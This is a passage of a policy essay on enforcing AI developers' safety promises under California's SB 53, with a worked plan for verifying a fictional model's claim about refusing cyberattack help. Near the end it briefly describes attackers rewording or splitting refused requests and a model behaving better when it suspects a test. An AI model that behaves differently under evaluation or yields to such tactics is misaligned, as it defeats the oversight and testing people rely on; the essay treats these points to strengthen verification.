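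Expected penalties are still far smaller than the gains when a developer breaks its framework repeatedly. A developer that does so in five releases has a 67 percent chance of getting caught at least once, but its expected penalties are $200,000 per release, or $1 million in total, while it gains $1.5 billion. Repeated violations make deterrence stronger only if later penalties are higher, as in New York, or if the first case leads investigators to look more closely.

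Raising the chance that a violation is proved helps in every row of the table. SB 53 does this mainly by protecting employees who report violations. The DWS case also followed a whistleblower's allegations. However, SB 53's protections for reporting catastrophic risks cover only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. An engineer outside that group who saw a colleague skip a test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

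The calculation also assumes that companies break rules deliberately. Some violations will come from haste or a careless reading of the rules. A higher penalty can make a company check more carefully, but it can't deter a violation the company doesn't know it is committing.

### Do these laws reward weak promises?

SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, so the developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Gallagher's main example is Anthropic, which published a separate and much thinner document for legal compliance just before the law took effect. In Gallagher's account, this document defines levels of risk without committing the company to specific safeguards. Anthropic's more detailed policy, which it has often rewritten, remains voluntary.

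A developer can also change the binding document, and has up to 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. If, before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had amended its framework to require the disputed safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy, the Midas Project would have had little to complain about under SB 53, even though the amendment would not have changed how safe the model was.

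Pao and colleagues, partners at a law firm that advises companies, recommend plain, nontechnical language in public statements because people are less likely to measure it against a legal or industry definition. They add that courts often treat general statements about safety as "puffery", sales talk that no reasonable person would rely on. This advice is sensible for their clients, but it removes the terms readers need to test a claim.

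However, a penalty that deters only gains below $200,000 also gives developers little reason to weaken their frameworks. The cost of a pause gives them a far stronger reason. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although Karnofsky doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions because of it. Developers probably also worry more about lawsuits by investors and state attorneys general than about SB 53's penalties.

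Legislators who want stronger enforcement therefore shouldn't just restore the $10 million penalty. If developers could still decide what to put in their frameworks, a tenfold increase in the penalty would give them a stronger reason to put in less. Legislators should also require minimum content, so that publishing an empty framework is itself a violation.

Gallagher wants an independent body to write the rules, as one does for financial accounting. Gallagher also reports the argument of Dean Ball, a critic of prescriptive regulation. Ball thinks AI changes too fast for policymakers to define good standards, and that SB 53's flexibility is arguably a strength. Anthropic's abandoned sixfold safety margin supports Ball's view, since a legislature would probably have picked a number no better and taken longer to correct it.

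A legislature could instead let developers set the numbers but require each framework to name, for each major risk, at least one test, the result that triggers action, and the action. Courts could also interpret ambiguous wording against the developer that wrote it, as they often do with contracts. OpenAI would then have gained nothing from the ambiguity if the Midas Project's reading was reasonable. SB 53 already requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which gives a judge some support for that approach, though less than an explicit rule would.

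### What a published framework makes possible

Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its framework, even if the company can rewrite that framework. The Midas Project based its complaint on OpenAI's framework and system card, without inside access, and made its allegation public within about a week of the release. Nolan reports that Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, considers SB 53 a very low floor because a developer can choose its own plan and change it, as long as it is honest and follows the current version. But under SB 53 the complaint could lead to a penalty, which a similar complaint in 2025 could not have done.

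Disputes have been clearest where the promises were most precise. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a specific honesty test. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent and argued that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Anyone can judge that argument because xAI had published the test and the limit. If xAI had promised only to take honesty seriously, nobody could have shown that it broke the promise.

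Google's case was harder to judge. Its framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google released a new version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations applied, then said it had carried out additional ones. The framework didn't settle whether Google had done enough, but the Midas Project could use it to ask a specific question, and Google disclosed more in its second answer than in its first.

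Published promises also matter in cases that don't involve SB 53's penalties. California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, and to prove that, the state has to show both what the company did and what it told people. OpenAI's statements about secure testing and constant monitoring are the evidence of what it told people.

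## A worked verification plan for one AI safety claim

Suppose a developer announces that its model, the fictional Kestrel 2, "does not give meaningful help with serious cyberattacks." Real companies make similar claims. Nobody can prove this claim false as worded, because if a customer shows that Kestrel 2 wrote part of an attack, the developer can answer that the help wasn't meaningful or the attack wasn't serious.

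### Rewriting the claim so that it can be false

The phrase "our model" needs attention first, because some models on sale can carry out serious attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classifies Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The developer of such a model can't claim that the model lacks this ability, only that refusals, filters and access rules keep it from people who would misuse it. Suppose Kestrel 2 is such a model.

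The claim must specify which users it covers for the same reason. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it would initially limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers. A check on an ordinary account can't show what one of those testers, or someone who stole a tester's password, could do.

| Question | Original claim | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | "Our model" | Kestrel 2, build 2.0.3, with the filters and instructions in force on 1 December 2026 |
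| Which users? | Not stated | Ordinary paying customers, but not vetted security firms or the developer's own staff |
| Which tools? | Not stated | Web search and a sealed environment for running code |
| What is a serious attack? | "Serious" | A break-in at any of 40 practice networks modelled on hospitals, banks and power companies |
| What is meaningful help? | "Meaningful" | An answer that completes a step on a list that outside experts fixed before testing |
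| How often may it fail? | "Does not" | In under 1 percent of single requests and under 10 percent of 40-hour attempts by expert attackers |
| Until when? | Not stated | 9 February 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the build, filters or tools |

The new version is less useful for advertising, and the developer would need separate claims for the vetted firms and its staff. A 1 percent failure rate isn't obviously safe, since an attacker who sends 100 independent requests would have a 63 percent chance of getting help at least once. But readers can now dispute whether the stated rate is low enough, which they couldn't do when the claim just said "does not".

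The list of steps can overstate how much Kestrel 2 helps an attacker, because the model may complete a step that the attacker could have looked up anyway. Only a trial with people can measure how much the model adds, and two biology studies show how to run one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), participants worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. One group had language models and the internet, while the other had the internet with all known AI tools blocked. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent.

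For Kestrel 2, testers could give both groups the practice networks and count the break-ins. If the true success rates were 5 and 17 percent, they would need about 105 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 5 and 10 percent, they would need about 435 in each. An eight-week trial would also take up most of the ten weeks for which the claim is valid. It would probably be more practical to run the trial on an earlier model, find out which steps people can't manage alone, and put those steps on the list.

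### What the public record should contain

A carbon registry gives each credit a public entry, and a safety claim needs one too. This is what the entry for Kestrel 2 would contain, beside the nearest equivalent in a typical voluntary carbon registry:

| Field | Entry for Kestrel 2 | Nearest equivalent for a carbon credit |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Build number, with digital fingerprints of the model, filters and instructions | Serial number |
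| Test conditions | 628 single requests and 30 expert attempts, with tools and filters switched on | Monitoring report |
| Comparison | People with web search and no AI, from the trial on the earlier model | Baseline in the project document |
| Result | Exact numbers of tests and failures | Tonnes credited |
| Tester | Name, and who selected it | Name of the auditor |
| Who paid | Payer, amount and any other business between the two | Usually none, though the project developer pays |
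| Known gaps | No tests in languages other than English, and none on vetted users | No standard field |
| Expiry | 9 February 2027 | Year of the emission cut |
| Corrections | Dated list, with the old figures still visible | Status, such as retired or cancelled |

Registries stop people from reselling retired credits, but they did not stop over-crediting. In the earlier forest example, the 560,000 credits that didn't represent a real tonne would all have had valid serial numbers. Registries also couldn't stop buyers from printing "carbon neutral" on a product. Five years after the fire at the Oregon project, the public record still had no figure for the project's losses.

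Publication did help outsiders find the errors. West and colleagues could count credits only for the forest projects that had published enough data. An AI record should therefore contain exact counts, which developers seldom publish. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine public disclosures by AI developers and found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and tests.

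Any number of customers can rely on the same safety test, so safety results have no equivalent of selling one carbon credit twice. The closest abuse is citing a result for a build it doesn't cover, which a precise build identifier makes easy to spot.

The developer should also have to register each series of tests before it starts. A model that fails 1 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of getting through a series of 299 tests without a failure. A developer that ran 14 such series would have about an even chance of at least one clean result, and could publish only that one. If the registry lists all 14, including any that the developer abandoned, readers can see that a single clean result could easily be due to chance.

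OpenAI's system card for Astra has a useful change log. On 22 September, for example, the company corrected its results on a health benchmark after finding that it had set up the test wrongly. But OpenAI runs the page and decides what to list. An outside body should hold Kestrel 2's record and keep every old version. Brundage and colleagues would also have audit findings expire automatically when their assumptions stop holding.

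### How much 299 clean tests prove

If each test fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the true failure rate is 1 percent, the chance of no failures in 299 tests is 0.99^299, or just under 5 percent. The testers therefore have just over a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

The same formula gives an upper bound when they see none. They look for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

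(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 299 clean tests, the bound is 1 percent. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that. Drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody saw in a trial, and regulators require it, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

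Ruling out rarer failures takes far more tests. Kaur calculates that bounding the failure rate at 0.1 percent takes 2,995 clean tests, and bounding it at 0.01 percent takes 29,956. The largest of the eight public test suites in the paper has 2,100 items. Kestrel 2 would have to fail less than about 0.05 percent of the time to keep an attacker with 100 independent tries below a 5 percent chance of success, and showing this would take about 5,840 clean tests.

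A single failure doesn't necessarily rule out the claim. Testers can support "under 1 percent" with no failures in 299 tests, one failure in 473, or two in 628, as long as they choose the number of tests in advance. If they choose 628 for Kestrel 2 and find two failures, the model passes with the most failures allowed.

That pass depends on the requests being properly different. If the testers wrote 63 requests and reworded each about ten times, the model's answers to the rewordings would tend to agree. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each request and *ρ* is the correlation between the answers. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.1, the 628 tests count as about 330 independent tests, the upper bound rises to roughly 1.9 percent, and Kestrel 2 fails. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate, but any positive correlation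 makes a clean result easier to get by luck.

The people or programs grading the answers can also miss failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who sees "zero events" to ask how thorough the search was. If Kestrel 2's graders catch only 80 percent of harmful answers, a 1 percent upper bound on the failure rate they detect implies a 1.25 percent upper bound on the actual rate.

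Finally, the record has to specify what counts as one test. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had generated five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report what share of those answers were harmful. That was the rate that mattered to users, because they receive individual answers.

### Attackers who learn from each refusal

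After a refusal, a real attacker can reword the request, split it into innocent-looking questions or open another account. The rule of three applies only to requests picked at random from the testers' list, so it doesn't bound this attacker's chance of success, however many listed requests Kestrel 2 refuses. A tester also can't count 299 linked tries by one expert as 299 tests. Kaur treats the whole campaign as a single trial, to be repeated from scratch with a different person.

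The claim about Kestrel 2 therefore includes a separate limit for expert attempts. If 30 experts each spend 40 hours and none succeeds, the upper bound on their success rate is 9.5 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent would take 299 failed attempts, or almost 12,000 hours, about six years of full-time work for one person.

An expert's failure to break a model is good evidence of safety only if the expert would have broken an unsafe one. Kaur gives the example of a method that breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. One failed attempt with this method cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the method also broke 85 percent of acceptable models, a failed attempt would cut the odds by only a third. Testers can check whether their experts are able to break an unsafe model by giving them a copy of Kestrel 2 without its safeguards, although that copy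 would be a flattering baseline to use in advertising.

Suppose that one of the 30 attempts succeeds. The observed rate is 3.3 percent, but the upper bound rises to about 15 percent, so the developer can no longer claim "under 10 percent". It can fix the flaw and test a new build from the beginning. It can also report that "Kestrel 2 helped with two of 628 requests, and one of 30 expert attempts succeeded." A hospital's security team would learn much more from that than from the original claim.

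OpenAI reports part of Astra's resistance in a similar way, by the number of attempts an attacker gets, and counts the model as successful only if it resists all of them. Those tests left out the filters OpenAI uses in its products, so they cover one layer of protection, while the claim about Kestrel 2 covers the whole service. Even a perfect record over 30 attempts would cover only the methods the experts knew in December, and someone may publish a new one in January that works on every copy of the model.

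If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the 299 and 3/*n* figures apply only to its behaviour under test. Running more of the same tests doesn't fix this, so the developer also has to sample real use.

### Tying the result to the model that customers use

A version name is weak evidence that the tested model and the deployed one are the same. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same prompt with the same settings to six OpenAI model names over two months. With each answer, OpenAI returned a code identifying the system that produced it. The four names with fixed dates, which researchers commonly treat as unchanging, each returned between 37 and 163 different codes. A new code may reflect a different server or a software update and needn't mean that the model behaved differently, but an outsider can't tell whether it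 did. OpenAI has since marked the code as deprecated.

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is more exact. It is a short string computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. The developer can publish a hash of Kestrel 2 without revealing the model, and the tester can publish a hash of the test questions without revealing them to attackers or to the developer. But customers see only the model's answers, so they can't compute the model's hash themselves.

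Secure hardware can close that gap. Some processors can run software in an enclave, an encrypted area that even the computer's owner can't read. The chip signs a statement of what it has loaded, using a secret key from the manufacturer. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to link a test to later use:

1. The enclave loads published software, and the chip signs a hash of it.
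2. The developer and the tester check the signature and send in the model and the tests in encrypted form, so neither sees the other's secrets.
3. The enclave runs the tests and signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, test code and questions. A public log stores the statement.
4. When a customer uses the model, another enclave checks that it has the same hash and attaches a signed statement to each answer.

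The prototype worked, but it ran a small, compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at about a hundredth of the normal speed. The paper's summary gives the cost as 21.7 times that of running the model on a graphics chip, but its price table implies about 48 times ($5.80 against $0.12 for the same amount of text). The lower figure leaves out the extra cost of the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure graphics chips to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

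A test on such a chip followed in November. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite against private questions that no model had processed before. The setup hid the questions from Google and the model from the outside evaluators. *Double Blind Evals* cites an overhead of less than 5 percent and describes legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

The evaluators still had to trust Google in several ways. They couldn't inspect all of the code that ran the model, Google's own service signed and verified the chip's statement, and outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check it. Google also owned the model and the cloud and employed half of the paper's 30 authors. Trask and colleagues disclose the technical gaps and plan to work on them. The procedure shuts down the enclave after the test, so it protects the secrecy of the questions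 but doesn't show that customers later get the same model.

Cryptographic proofs could replace some of the trust in hardware. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full proof that a particular model produced an answer can take hundreds of seconds. The paper's own method checks only a sample of the computation and takes milliseconds. If the developer refuses to cooperate, outsiders can send the model a fixed set of questions at intervals and look for changes in its answers. However, Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a developer who knows the questions can tune a new version to answer them like the old one.

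For Kestrel 2, the hash has to cover the filters and instructions as well as the model, because the claim is about the safeguards. If the developer tightens a filter to block a new attack, the service becomes safer but no longer matches the record. The developer should make the change at once and let the testers repeat a short set of tests afterwards.

### A correct calculation with false inputs

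Carbon accounting has the same gap between a valid proof and a true claim. Man, Jaffer and colleagues (2025), in *Emission Impossible*, propose letting a cloud company prove a customer's share of its emissions without revealing its total electricity use. The formula is simple:

customer's emissions = emissions per megawatt-hour × total electricity × customer's share

If a data centre uses 50,000 megawatt-hours of electricity at 0.4 tonnes of emissions each, a customer responsible for 2 percent accounts for 400 tonnes. If the company leaves out the meters that record half of that electricity, the result drops to 200 tonnes, but the proof is still valid because the multiplication is correct. The paper acknowledges that input values "could be made up". It proposes meters that sign their own readings, but someone could still wire a meter wrongly or leave it out. Man and colleagues therefore also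 suggest checking the totals against electricity payments in the company's audited accounts.

A signed test result for Kestrel 2 can be just as correct and just as misleading. The chip can show that a particular program ran 628 questions on a particular model and counted two failures, but not that the questions were hard enough, that the grader recognised harmful answers or that the model would behave the same way outside a test.

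It also can't show that the developer has no other copy running. Billing records could help, as they do for electricity. If the developer charged customers for 240 million answers and only 80 million came with a signed statement, the other 160 million came from a system that nobody has shown to be the one tested.

### What only people inside can see

Staff may know about an unregistered test or a second copy of the model long before any outsider does. Internal auditors, whose job is to look for such things, work for the company but report to its board, which gives them some independence from the managers whose work they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the auditors' possible work at an AI developer into three levels. Checks on the model itself give the most direct evidence but cost the most and become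 outdated fastest. Checks on surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, stay valid longer. Checks on who may approve or block a release are the cheapest and stay valid longest.

Kestrel 2's internal auditors should therefore leave most of the attack testing to outsiders. The auditors can compare the registered tests with the company's computing logs, confirm that the released build is the tested one, and find out whether anyone overruled the safety team. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. The weakness of internal audit is the board, which may share the managers' wish to release the model and can usually keep an unfavourable report private.

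Whistleblower protection is for when the board knows of a problem and does nothing. SB 53 requires large developers in California to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give whoever made a report monthly updates on the investigation. But its protections for reporting catastrophic risks cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they would not cover a contractor who graded Kestrel 2's answers. The developer could extend the same rights by contract to contractors and outside testers, and promise not to use confidentiality agreements against anyone who reports to a regulator. The public record should name that regulator.

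Some reports will be mistaken, and a careless one could reveal how to get past the safeguards, so the regulator needs a secure way to receive them. Even a secure channel won't help if nobody notices the problem or everyone who notices it is afraid to report it.

### The whole plan

The table adds the safeguards from earlier sections to those for Kestrel 2.

| Safeguard | Failure it blocks | Main cost | What still gets through |
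|---|---|---|---|
| A claim with a version, users, tools, limits and a date | Wording that nobody can disprove | Weaker advertising | A precise claim about an unimportant risk |
| Public record, with tests registered in advance | Hidden failures and results cited for the wrong build | Staff time and some loss of secrecy | Accurate records of a bad test |
| Trial against people without the model | Credit or blame for help that people could find anyway | Hundreds of participants and several months | Skilled attackers, if the trial used novices |
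| Fixed number of independent tests | Common failures, and stopping at a lucky moment | Thousands of tests for rare failures | Failures too rare to sample |
| Expert attempts, with an unprotected copy as a check | Safeguards that stop only simple requests | About 1,200 expert hours for 30 attempts | Methods that the experts don't know |
| Hashes and secure hardware | A switch to a different model after the test | Slower or dearer service and much legal work | Bad tests, other copies and flaws in the hardware |
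| Expiry date and checks on real use | Old results, and good behaviour only under test | Repeated testing and risks to users' privacy | Harm that happens before anyone detects it |
| Random assignment of testers and back-checks | Testers who please the developer to get more work | A levy and a second team | Mistakes that both teams make |
| Internal audit | Gaps between company records and practice | Salaries and delays to releases | A board that ignores or hides the findings |
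| Whistleblower protection | Concealment by managers or the board | False alarms and possible leaks | Problems that nobody notices or dares to report |
| Penalties larger than the gain from cheating | Deliberate false claims | Investigations, and more cautious promises | Honest mistakes and violations that nobody can prove |
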